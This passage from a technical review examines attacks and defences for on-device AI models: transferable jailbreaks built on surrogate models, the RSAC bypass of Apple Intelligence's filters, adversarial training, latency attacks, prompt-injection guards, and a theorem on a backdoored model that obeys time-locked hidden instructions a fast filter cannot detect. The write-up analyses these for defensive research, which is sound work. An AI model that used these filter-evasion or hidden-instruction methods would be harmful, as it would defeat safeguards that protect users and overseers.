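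In PGP, the attacker fine-tunes some surrogates and records which prompts also work on them. The attacker then finds a pattern in the released model's activations that distinguishes those prompts from the rest, and searches for new prompts that produce it. For models derived from Llama 2 7B, patterns in the deeper layers predicted with roughly 75% accuracy or better whether a prompt would work on an unseen version. This held even when the target was a mathematics model and none of the surrogates were. Tan and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal structure intact, including its weaknesses. PGP's improvement over GCG supports this explanation, since a pattern unrelated to transfer would help the search little.

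The surrogate does not have to share the target's weights. Prompts developed on one released model and tried on descendants of another usually did worse, but many pairings still had success rates above 60%. Storing the fine-tuned model at 8 or 4 bits hardly changed the results. These findings make Gemma 4 a plausible surrogate for Gemini Nano 4, although the only Gemma model Tan and colleagues tested was an early one, and they did not test Gemini Nano. Google may also have changed Gemini Nano 4 more than a short fine-tuning would.

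Existing defences reduced PGP's success only modestly. With Circuit Breakers, one of the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, it was still 52.0 to 66.8% on the four model families tested. Tan and colleagues propose a defence, PGP-Guard, which reduced it to between 18.2% and 31.2%. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the released model's weights without changing its answers, so fine-tuning starts from a different internal arrangement than the one the attacker has studied. However, Tan and colleagues concede that an attacker with white-box access to the protected model could approximate the secret changes. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can prevent that access, but a phone maker may be giving it to every customer.

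### Identical copies and altered copies

An attacker who owns the same build as the victim doesn't need a surrogate. App stores generally give every user the same package, and unless the software adds some randomness, an input that fools the model on one phone will fool it on all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a cross-node attack in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. They propose VeilNN, which gives each user a slightly different model. Their experiments therefore measure how often an attack built on one of VeilNN's variants also works on another.

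VeilNN creates variants of a model by adding groups of units whose effects initially cancel out, splitting and merging layers, and altering the weights. The tests used five standard attacks on image classifiers, the largest type of which was a vision transformer. Each attack altered images to fool one variant, and the researchers counted how often the same images fooled the others. At medium strength, VeilNN stopped 49.19% of the attacks on average, so about half still fooled the other variants. The variants' performance on ordinary images differed from the original's by an average of 3.29%.

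Most of the alternatives did far worse than VeilNN. Adversarial training stopped no attacks from transferring between phones, but that was almost inevitable because every phone had the same model. The comparison does not measure how hard it was to fool the first phone. A network with random elements stopped at most 5.19% of attacks, which fell to 0.78% when the attacker had ten tries. Retraining the model separately for each user worked better, though no maker can do this for every download. It stopped 44% of attacks, falling to 30% as the permitted change to the image grew, while VeilNN's rate fell from 57% to 35%.

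An overlapping team then proposed boundary-aware model obfuscation (BMO). Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, start from the decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that a classifier gives different labels. An attack pushes an image across this line, so if the line runs differently on each phone, a push that works on one may fall short on another. BMO treats each row of weights *w* as an arrow with a length *m* and a direction *d*. It adds random noise *δ* to the direction and restores the original length:

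$$w' = m\,\frac{d+\delta}{\lVert d+\delta\rVert}$$

For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding noise of (0.1, −0.1) changes the direction to (0.7, 0.7), and restoring the length gives weights of about (3.54, 3.54). The maker does this once per copy, without retraining, and can limit the noise to the largest entries. The team argues that the lengths mostly determine the labels of ordinary inputs while the directions shape the boundary. Their tests partly support this. Noise in the directions stopped far more attacks than noise in the lengths, but it could also reduce accuracy more, with losses of up to 6.55 percentage points.

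BMO stopped 68.68% of cross-node attacks on average, compared with 22.32% for the best alternative, and accuracy fell by 1.08 points to 97.54%. The 68.68% is not directly comparable with VeilNN's 49.19%, because any wrong label counted as a successful attack in the VeilNN tests, while in the BMO tests the classifier had to choose one particular wrong label. A particular wrong label is harder to produce on an unfamiliar model, so the stricter definition probably accounts for some of BMO's lead over VeilNN.

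Both defences are much weaker if the attacker has the original model from which the maker produced the variants. Even at its highest noise setting, BMO then stopped only 45.99% of attacks, compared with 89.33% when the attacker had one phone's copy. With VeilNN, having the original raised the attack success rate from 45.51% to 80.03%. An attacker might approximate the original by buying several phones and averaging the weights of their models. If the noise on each copy is independent, averaging 25 copies reduces it to about a fifth. VeilNN's changes to the layers would make this harder. Zhang and colleagues allow for such an attacker in the BMO paper but do not measure how many phones the attacker would need.

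Someone with a single phone could also add BMO's kind of noise to their own copy many times and search for an input that fools most of the noisy versions. Averaging over random changes this way defeated the random-resizing defence in 2018. The BMO tests used standard attack algorithms, so the 68.68% may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

Neither team tested a language model. Tan and colleagues' results are discouraging here, because fine-tuning also gives each model different weights, yet most of the PGP prompts still carried over. If every device had its own version of the model, the maker would also have millions of builds instead of one, and could test only a few of them.

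### What trusted hardware protects

Makers can instead try to keep the weights out of the owner's reach. Many phone processors include Arm TrustZone, which divides the device into an ordinary part that runs the operating system and apps, and a trusted part whose memory the ordinary part cannot read. Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM to run language models in the trusted part. TZ-LLM is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over the operating system from stealing the weights, or intermediate results that would help reconstruct them. It does not cover physical attacks on the memory chips, whose contents TrustZone leaves unencrypted, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

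TZ-LLM runs the model with the same weights inside the trusted part, so a hostile message still produces the same bad output. The attacker does lose access to the gradients, which can matter a great deal. In the tests on small app models, white-box attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as black-box ones. But a search attack needs only the visible replies, and a surrogate attack like PGP needs nothing from the target.

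The main difficulty in building such a system is memory. TrustZone can only protect continuous stretches of it, and an eight-billion-weight model at 8 bits needs about 8 GB. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps. Clearing the space for each request, starting the software, and reading and decrypting the weights add up to 11.6 seconds before the first word. Because a language model uses its weights in a predictable order, TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by loading later weights while the model computes with earlier ones.

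The TZ-LLM experiments used a small computer board with 16 GB of memory and four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights. Compared with an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage for each request, TZ-LLM increased the average wait for the first token by 5.2 to 28.3% and slowed later tokens by 1.3 to 4.9%.

TZ-LLM compares less well with an unprotected model that is already in memory. Its overhead on the first token was then 8.1 to 21.2% on two benchmarks with longer prompts, but 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chat messages, where loading takes up most of the wait. Keeping some of the weights in protected memory between requests reduces the delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

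### The Apple Intelligence case

RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model, described in *Rotten Apples*, is a rare test of a shipping product. The researchers carried it out without the weights. Like any app developer, they could send text to the model and read its reply, but they found no way around the filters.

The attack had to defeat the two filters and the model's own training against harmful requests. If either filter detects unsafe content, the request fails. To take control of the model, the researchers used a type of optimised text that one of them had helped to develop in 2024. It makes a model carry out whatever instruction accompanies it, so an attacker can change the instruction without repeating the optimisation. The researchers then used a long-known way of disguising text to hide the harmful words from both filters, and this usually got past the model's own training as well.

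RSAC does not say which model it used to optimise the text. It could have used an open model as a surrogate.

For each test, the researchers randomly combined a task for the model, an offensive sentence for it to produce and a Wikipedia paragraph to surround the hostile instruction. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, so the true success rate for such combinations is likely between about 67% and 83%.

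These tests showed that hostile text could make Apple's model produce a sentence its safeguards should have blocked, but they did not involve stealing anyone's data. RSAC suggests that an attacker might have reached health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. That is plausible if those apps gave the model access to such data, but the researchers report no attack on either app.

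RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than one million people already use apps that could expose them to the attack. It counted App Store reviews for apps that Apple had highlighted, assumed that 0.5 to 5% of customers write one, and estimated how many downloads were recent enough to include the on-device model. The assumption about reviews alone produces a tenfold range, since 10,000 reviews could mean 200,000 customers or two million. A separate figure of at least 200 million refers to devices that could run Apple Intelligence in December 2025, and most of their owners may never have installed such an app.

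Apple released the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days after RSAC reported the attack on 15 October 2025.

RSAC's two posts and SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* don't mention a retest of the hardened version, and RSAC does not describe Apple's changes. If Apple blocked only the disguise, an attacker could look for another and keep the optimised text. If Apple also trained the model to resist that text, the attacker would have to replace both the disguise and the text. A retest now would also need to include iOS 27, because its on-device models are new.

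## Why does adversarial training protect mainly against the attacks it trained on?

Keeping a model's weights secret, or giving each phone different weights, makes the model's weaknesses harder to find but does not remove them. Adversarial training is meant to remove them, but it only removes those that the developers' own attacks expose during training.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Let *x* be an input such as a photograph, *y* its correct label and *θ* the model's weights. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The developers choose a set Δ of changes that an attacker may make, then look for the weights that solve:

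$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum finds the most damaging allowed change *δ* for each example, 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over the training data, and the outer minimum selects the weights that make this average lowest. This is the phone maker's problem from the first section, except that the maker now chooses only the weights and the attacker can choose only from the changes in Δ. If the loss were small for every change in Δ, no attack within Δ would work, but the formula does not limit the loss for changes outside Δ.

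For photographs, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Each training step starts by adding a random change within that limit. The software then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel two levels in the direction that increases the loss. It pulls any pixel that has moved more than eight levels from its original value back to the limit. It computes the gradient and moves the pixels seven times, a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Finally, it trains the model on the altered photograph with the correct label, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

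When the same photograph comes up again, the weights have changed, so the software starts a new search from scratch. The new search matters because correcting the model's answer to one altered photograph can leave it wrong on many similar ones. When Mądry and colleagues replaced the seven small steps with a single large one, networks trained with larger limits on the alterations learned to handle the narrow range of images that one step produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

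Testing a defence only against a fixed collection of old attacks is also misleading. One of the team's adversarially trained networks classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. It scored 86.0% on photographs altered to fool an ordinary network of the same design, but 64.2% on photographs altered to fool a separately trained copy with the same adversarial training. When the attack used the network's own weights, it scored 50.0%, and increasing that attack from seven steps to 20 reduced the score to 45.8%. A tester who used only the photographs made to fool the ordinary network would have concluded that the attack hardly worked, but someone who had extracted the weights from a phone could run the 20-step attack.

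### Changes outside the allowed set

Adversarial training still works fairly well against an attack that searches the same set Δ in a new way. For several example images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points and reached almost the same loss each time, so they expected other gradient attacks to do little better. An attack that optimised a different quantity left the photograph network with 46.8% accuracy, close to the 45.8% under PGD.

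This protection may not extend to a different kind of change. Suppose two simple models each compute a weighted average of the brightness of a 100-by-100-pixel image. Model A gives all 10,000 pixels equal weight, while Model B uses only a square of 100 pixels. Each model changes its label if its average shifts by more than 10 levels.

An attacker who may change every pixel by up to eight levels can shift either average by at most eight, so neither model's label changes. Suppose the attacker instead uses a bright sticker that raises 100 pixels by 200 levels each. Model A's average shifts by 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 levels. If the sticker covers model B's square, its average shifts by 200 levels and the label changes. Training against tiny changes gives developers no reason to prefer A over B, because the worst allowed change shifts both averages equally.

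The sticker is easy to see, but there may be nobody checking the robot's camera images. The limit of eight levels suits an attacker who must hide the change from a person. It is also mathematically convenient, because software can enforce it by clipping each pixel. Neither reason makes it a good description of what someone can do to a robot with a printed pattern.

Experiments with text show a similar limit. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on a minimal selection of attacks, which included inserting extra characters into words. The filter used BERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than those in today's phone assistants. Compared with a version trained on the full range of attacks, it was at most 2.3 points worse against five unfamiliar attacks of the same class. The gap was 4.0 points for an attack that reorders the text and 19.8 points for homoglyphs,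 characters that look alike but have different computer codes. The training therefore helped against some unseen attacks, as long as they resembled the ones used in training.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarial training protects image classifiers poorly when the attacker works under a different kind of limit from the one used in training. The paper proposes a rival defence, purification, which cleans an input before the model receives it, so this result favours its own method. But the result agrees with the spam experiment and with the training objective.

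Developers can enlarge Δ by training on several kinds of change at once, but they have to know every kind in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead proposes retraining the model whenever a new attack appears. For a model on a phone, each retraining could require sending out a full set of weights, and attackers could use the new attack until the update arrived.

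### Cost and capacity

Ordinary training runs each example through the model once to get an answer and once in reverse to compute the gradient. Adversarial training with a *K*-step attack adds *K* such pairs of passes before the weight update, for a total of about *K* + 1 pairs. With seven steps, training that would have taken one day takes about eight days. The extra computation runs in the maker's data centre and adds no work for the phone, but the maker has to repeat it for every model it trains separately.

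Training with a single attack step needs only two pairs of forward and backward passes, but it is particularly prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list this problem among the main difficulties of the field.

Adversarial training also requires more model capacity than ordinary training. A robust classifier has to put every allowed variation of a training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, not just the image itself, and this generally requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The loss under attack fell as the team increased the networks' size.

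*Robustness Tokens* (2025) shows a similar trend in DINOv2, a family of foundation models for images. The researchers added a few extra tokens to each model's input and trained only those, using PGD as the attack. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, all three model sizes scored below 2% without the tokens. With them, the small model scored 29.5%, the base model 46.4% and the large model 60.1%. The added tokens need little enough computation for a phone, but the small model, which would fit most easily, gained the least. From the paper's description, AutoAttack seems to have targeted the original models rather than the protected ones. If so, an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

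It isn't clear how far these results apply to a phone's language model. The networks that collapsed in 2017 were tiny, while Apple's smaller on-device model has three billion weights. But that model also has to learn far more than ten kinds of photograph. A maker could try to avoid the problem by training a large model and compressing it, but compression can remove trained behaviour.

### Language models

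The inner search is much harder with text because it has to choose between whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. If GCG used 256,000 queries per training example, it would need 2.56 billion queries to attack 10,000 examples once each. By then, further updates would have changed the model and made many of the attacks obsolete.

Developers often train on attacks prepared in advance. StruQ and MetaSecAlign were trained to ignore such simulated prompt injections, but neither withstood the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

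Another approach searches for attacks among the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model converts each token into before processing it, and these numbers can change gradually, as pixel values can. Zhao and colleagues describe a method that adds harmful changes to the embeddings while training models such as BERT. This makes gradient steps practical again, but the new set Δ matches real attacks poorly. Many altered embeddings correspond to no token, so nobody could type them, and an attacker who rewrites an entire message may end up far outside the small region around the original embeddings.

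Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal activations move away from those of the original model on harmful text and stay the same on harmless text. The training does not search for attacking inputs. The developers reasoned that any jailbreak has to make the model represent harmful content at some point, so disrupting that representation should stop even attacks nobody had thought of. This idea is more promising than collecting jailbreaks, since the defence would not depend on how a request was phrased.

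It nevertheless failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack in 2025. The training could only disrupt activations that the developers' examples produced, and the attackers may have found inputs that led to harmful answers through other activations. If so, training on activations left the same kind of gap as training on inputs. Training on prepared injections did no better in the 2026 results. The best attack algorithms in *Claudini* beat the 70-billion-weight MetaSecAlign even more often than the 8-billion-weight version.

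### Attacks that slow a device down

Adversarial training usually teaches a model to keep giving the right answer. On a constrained device, an attacker can also do harm with a latency attack, which makes the system do extra work so that it misses a deadline or drains its battery. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that such an attack can leave the answer unchanged, in which case a test that measures only accuracy won't detect it.

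Most of the research on cameras concerns object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture. These are specialised models rather than foundation models, but they run on similar hardware to robot foundation models and face similar deadlines. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares them and removes the duplicates. Beyond a certain number of boxes, doubling the number quadruples the time this step takes. The attacker alters the picture so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes around objects that don't exist. In *Overload* (2023), this made a single image take about ten times as long to process on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras.

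Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, developed an adversarial training method for this attack that takes the device's speed into account. Let *n* be the number of boxes that reach NMS, *v* the speed at which the device compares boxes and *b* the rate at which it moves data between its main and graphics processors. If the system has time *T* for each picture and the detector's neural network uses *T*ₙₑₜ of it, NMS has to finish in the remainder:

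$$\alpha \frac{n^2}{v} + \beta \frac{n}{b} < T - T_{\text{net}}$$

The constants *α* and *β* come from measurements on the device. At 30 frames a second, *T* is 33.3 milliseconds. Suppose the network takes 20 of these, moving data takes almost no time, and comparing 1,000 boxes takes 2 milliseconds. The device can then handle about 2,580 boxes before it misses the deadline. If another device compares boxes half as fast, its limit is about 1,820. (As printed, the paper's own solution for *n* has a sign error that would allow fewer boxes when there is more time.)

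False boxes appear more easily in the background than on real objects, so during training the software masks the objects and attacks mainly the background. A larger mask preserves more accuracy on ordinary pictures but allows more false boxes under attack. The method adjusts the mask to how many boxes the device can process in time.

On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence brought a detector under attack back up from 13 to 43 frames a second. The team also converted its detectors to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running models faster, and timed them on four graphics processors. The table shows the time per picture in milliseconds for two versions of the YOLO detector.

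| Device | Detector | No attack or defence | Overload attack, no defence | Overload attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | YOLOv5s | 30.8 | 418.5 | 31.0 |
| Jetson Orin NX | YOLOv5s | 19.2 | 87.7 | 19.9 |
| GTX 1650 Ti laptop | YOLOv5s | 14.1 | 64.9 | 14.0 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super desktop | YOLOv5s | 6.3 | 28.6 | 6.3 |
| Jetson Xavier NX | YOLOv8s | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
| Jetson Orin NX | YOLOv8s | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
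| GTX 1650 Ti laptop | YOLOv8s | 13.8 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super desktop | YOLOv8s | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The defence worked on every device in the table, although the newer YOLOv8s hardly needed it. These tests do not show whether a detector trained to one device's limit is safe on a slower one, because Wang and colleagues do not say which device's limit they used for the models they moved between devices.

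The defence reduced accuracy much more on driving images than on a general collection. On unaltered images, YOLOv5s's detection score fell from 73.3 to 68.9 out of 100 for the general collection and from 50.7 to 34.6 for driving, where a missed deadline would matter most. Under the three attacks tested, the defended detector was fast again but scored only between 25.1 and 28.8 on the driving images, so it still missed much of what was on the road.

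All three were existing attacks, and Wang and colleagues report none designed around their defence. The training attack also maximised a quantity closely related to the one in Overload, so the test was close to what the detector had trained on. An adaptive attacker could concentrate on the areas the mask left out. Wang and colleagues found that false objects are easier to create when they suit the scene, such as cars on a racetrack. They suggested further training against such objects, but do not report how the defended detector handles an attack that creates them.

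### Are latency attacks practical?

Gu and colleagues review an independent evaluation in which Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published NMS attacks on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or sizes, so an attacker needs to know the exact detector, which is a serious obstacle only for someone who doesn't own the same device. Monteuuis and colleagues also calculated that if NMS ran on a graphics processor, an attacker could not generate enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000 boxes to NMS, compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5, which may help explain why YOLOv8s slowed so little in the table.

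The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a delay of 87.7 milliseconds on the Orin misses a 33-millisecond deadline but meets a 100-millisecond one. The 418.5-millisecond figure for the Xavier doesn't fit the calculation, possibly because part of NMS ran on the main processor in Wang and colleagues' setup.

Newer detectors avoid NMS. Wang and colleagues timed two of them and found that the number of objects in a picture made little difference to running time. However, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed in *TrackFlood* that an attacker can instead overload the tracker to which a robot or car often passes its detections. The tracker matches detections with the objects it is already following. False detections gave it more to match but left the detector's running time within 1% of normal.

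On a Jetson AGX Orin running a widely used tracker, nearly invisible changes of up to eight brightness levels increased the total time by 9 to 47% and caused no missed 33-millisecond deadlines. With more visible changes of up to 32 levels, the worst combination took 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline. A detector trained to keep NMS fast could pass its own test while the complete system still ran late.

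### Limiting the work

Capping the amount of work doesn't require the system to recognise an attack. For example, the system can pass only the 500 most confident boxes to NMS, however many the detector proposes. A popular YOLO package also reports at most 300 objects by default, but it applies this limit after NMS has compared the boxes, so the limit spares the tracker some of the load but saves no time in NMS.

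TrackShield, which Gu and colleagues also review, limits the tracks and detections that enter each matching step. The SlowTrack attack increased tracking time on a Jetson AGX Orin from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame. TrackShield reduced that time to 6.27 milliseconds and added about one millisecond of its own processing. It did not restore tracking accuracy, and its developers did not test it against an attack adapted to it.

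Caps also discard real objects in a crowded scene. The cap in *TrackFlood* that brought one detector's total time back to within 1% of normal kept only 42% of the detections from unaltered pictures. An attacker can stay below the cap at each stage and still overload the whole system, unless something limits the total.

Each output token takes another pass through a language model, so output length is a natural thing to cap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish attacks that make a model elaborate far more than a task needs from those that trap it in repetition. On a phone, either could keep the owner waiting and drain the battery. The software that runs the model can stop both at a fixed limit by enforcing a maximum number of output tokens, but this may cut off a long answer that the user wanted. Telling the model to be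 brief doesn't guarantee a limit, because the model may ignore the instruction.

Adversarial training has had mixed results against attacks that slow down language models. Some versions of BERT save computation by stopping at an early layer once their confidence is high enough, and an attack can keep that confidence low. In one study that Gu and colleagues describe, training on text with randomly swapped words lowered the average stopping layer under attack from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, which was no later than normal, but it also reduced accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points. A broader audit of three early-stopping designs found that adversarial training failed and that cleaning up the input, for instance with a conversational model, worked better. On a phone, the conversational model could easily use more energy than early stopping saves.

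Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested the defences in their review against an adaptive latency attacker, but they also describe one such test. The test used a device that handles easy pictures itself and sends difficult ones to a server. The attack makes easy pictures look difficult, which overloads the server. As defences, researchers tried twelve ways of preprocessing the pictures, including compression, blurring and random resizing. They then adapted the attack with the two techniques that had defeated obfuscated gradients in 2018, a substitute gradient and averaging over random changes. With each of the twelve defences, the adapted attack again made the device send at least 99.8% of the attacked pictures to the server.

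## Can a small filter protect the model behind it?

A cap on output length can stop an attack that drains the battery, but it can't stop a short reply from leaking a private message. An input filter might block the hostile text that prompts such a reply, but a filter on a phone has to be small, so it may miss hostile instructions that the larger model can decipher and follow.

### Scores and thresholds

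A guard model scores text, for instance by estimating the probability that it is harmful. If the score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the text or returns a standard refusal. Some guards also check the main model's reply, which gives them more evidence but makes the user wait for the whole reply before seeing any of it.

Raising a filter's threshold makes it block fewer harmless messages but miss more hostile ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better filter can reduce both errors at once. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 harmless messages and ten hostile ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it might block 50 harmless messages and miss one hostile one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might reduce the number of harmless messages blocked to five but increase the number of hostile ones missed to four.

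Hostile messages are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Let *π* be the share of messages that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile messages that the filter catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of blocked messages that really are hostile is:

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one message in 1,000 is hostile, a filter that catches every attack but also blocks 1% of harmless messages will be wrong about ten of every 11 messages it blocks. An owner who keeps losing harmless messages may well switch the filter off.

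Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *PromptArmor* when they changed only a guard's instructions. They asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, to find prompt injections in data an agent was about to process. It missed 60.24% of the contaminated data and flagged 0.06% of the clean data. When they added a definition of prompt injection to the instructions, it missed only 15.74% of the contaminated data but flagged 11.24% of the clean data. The attack success rate fell from 34.50% to 6.84%, but the agent also completed fewer user tasks under attack, down from 70.07% to 51.35%.

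### The same words in two contexts

A filter can make some mistakes whatever its threshold or size. Suppose an email contains the sentence "Please send the signed contract to the address below." If the owner has told the assistant to act on the email's requests, it should send the contract. If the owner only wanted a summary, the same sentence may be an injected instruction.

A filter that receives only the email has the same input whether the email is hostile or legitimate, so it cannot treat the two cases differently. If 20% of the emails with this wording are hostile, a filter that blocks them all is wrong 80% of the time, and one that passes them all is wrong 20% of the time. Without more information, no filter can have an error rate below 20% on these emails. Filters that look for dangerous subjects have particular trouble here because contracts are not a dangerous subject.

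PromptArmor gives the guard the user's task as well as the data. The guard copies out any instructions that would divert the agent from that task, ordinary software deletes the matching text, and the agent continues with what remains. This works when the user has asked for a summary, but it helps less when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever an email says, because an attacker's instruction then looks like part of the task.

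### How PromptArmor did against an adaptive attacker

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on the AgentDojo benchmark with agents built on GPT-4.1. Without a defence, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded for 54.53% of the attacker's goals. When GPT-4.1 also served as PromptArmor's guard, no attack succeeded, and the guard flagged only 0.56% of the clean data. GPT-4.1 was evidently much better at spotting injections when asked to look for them than at ignoring them while doing something else.

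The team then used AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates, tries them and develops the ones that succeed on more tasks. It ran against agents protected by PromptArmor, so the attack was adaptive. The five best templates achieved only 0.34% of the attacker's goals. When the team turned PromptArmor off, the same templates achieved 36.99%, compared with 70.48% for templates developed against undefended agents. Adapting the templates to evade PromptArmor seems to have roughly halved their success against undefended agents.

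This is good evidence that the guard can resist an attacker who can reword a template and see whether it worked. But AgentVigil could not compute gradients, and Shi and colleagues left out white-box attacks because most models used in agents are available only as black boxes. AgentVigil's feedback also came from successes, which were so rare that it had little to learn from. An attacker who could see the guard's confidence, as the search by Nasr and colleagues could with other filters, would learn more from each failure.

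Leaving out white-box attacks makes sense for GPT-4.1, which runs in a data centre. A phone maker would have to use a guard that fits on the phone, and anyone who extracted the guard's weights could compute gradients for a white-box attack.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Better training or instructions might improve a small filter, but there is a limit to what they can guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably recognise hostile prompts.

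The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set number of steps to solve, and the steps have to happen one after another, so extra processors don't help. The best-known version asks for the value of:

$$r^{\,2^t} \bmod n$$

Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r*, take the remainder, square that, and so on, *t* times. With *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

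The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can feasibly find them from *n*. Cryptographers believe that there is no shortcut without the primes, but they have not proved it. A quantum computer could break this version, and newer puzzles are based on problems that may resist quantum computers.

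The theorem also requires the filter to run for far fewer steps than the model. If the model can run for about *t* steps, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than *t* to the power *ε*, an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If *ε* were one half, the filter for a model that could take a trillion steps would be limited to roughly a million. The theorem does not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

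The last main premise is that the model can be chosen to suit the argument. For any language model, Ball and colleagues describe a modified version that almost always behaves like the original on ordinary prompts. It also checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle, which it has time to solve but the filter does not, and obeys the instruction locked inside. As long as ordinary prompts are varied enough, an attacker can hide such a puzzle in a prompt that looks like any other.

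Under these premises, any sufficiently fast filter treats the two kinds of prompt almost identically:

$$\Pr[\text{blocks a hidden attack}] \approx \Pr[\text{blocks an ordinary prompt}]$$

A filter that blocks 1% of ordinary prompts will therefore block only about 1% of the hidden attacks. To catch half of the attacks, it would have to block about half of ordinary prompts.

So no developer can build a fast filter that is guaranteed to work in front of every possible model. This matters most to a company that doesn't trust the model it uses, for instance because someone else trained it and might have planted hidden behaviour. Two further versions of the theorem, in which the model cooperates with the attacker using a secret or public key, extend the result to much slower filters, including some that take longer to run than the model.

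The theorem does not show that the language model on any real phone solves hidden puzzles, or that a filter must fail against ordinary jailbreaks and injections. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but point out that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real thefts. The main theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. They answer that such a filter would itself need protection, and that it could simply replace the untrusted model. The second point is less convincing for a guard trained only to classify text, because it could not write the owner's summaries.

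Checking the model's output avoids some of these problems, because harmful content, such as an offensive word, may be plain to see by then. But Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can fail when the harm is hard to recognise, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For example, it may be impossible to tell from a reply whether sending a contract to a particular address will hurt the owner.

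### The gap in deployed systems

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, tested whether the gap between filter and model matters in unmodified systems. They designed attacks that require more computation than a lightweight filter can perform but no more than the main model can. The attacks achieved all 12 harmful goals tested on Google Gemini, DeepSeek Chat and xAI's Grok, and 11 of 12 on Mistral's Le Chat. Simpler attacks failed on these systems.

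The team also tested 14 openly released guard models on 4,000 attack prompts. Filters that reasoned before giving a verdict could catch the attacks, but they took 3 to 70 times as long. If a filter normally takes a tenth of a second, the wait would be 0.3 to 7 seconds.

Twelve goals is a small sample, and success against these four products doesn't extend the theorem to all models. But it does show that the weakness isn't limited to a model built for the purpose. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that input filters are still useful but cannot be the only defence.

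### The numbers for a three-billion-weight model

A phone's main model is small, so the gap between it and its filter can be small too. If the main model has three billion weights, the maker could close the gap with a filter of the same size.

At 4 bits per weight, the two models together take up 3 GB, half the memory of a 6 GB phone, before counting the operating system and apps. The maker can save memory by using one model for both jobs, as Shi and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. The main drawback is then the extra time, though an attacker also has only one set of weights to study.

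To estimate the delay, suppose the phone can process 500 tokens of input a second and write 20 tokens a second. The owner receives a 500-token message and wants a 100-token summary.

| Guard (three billion weights) | First word appears after | Summary finished after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 second | 6 seconds |
| Checks the message and gives an immediate verdict | 2 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Writes 200 tokens of reasoning about the message first | 12 seconds | 17 seconds |
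| Checks the message and the finished summary | 7.2 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The immediate verdict doubles the wait for the first word but lengthens the total wait by only a sixth. The reasoning guard would have the best chance against the attacks of Fairoze and colleagues, but it nearly triples the total wait, which few device owners would accept for every message.

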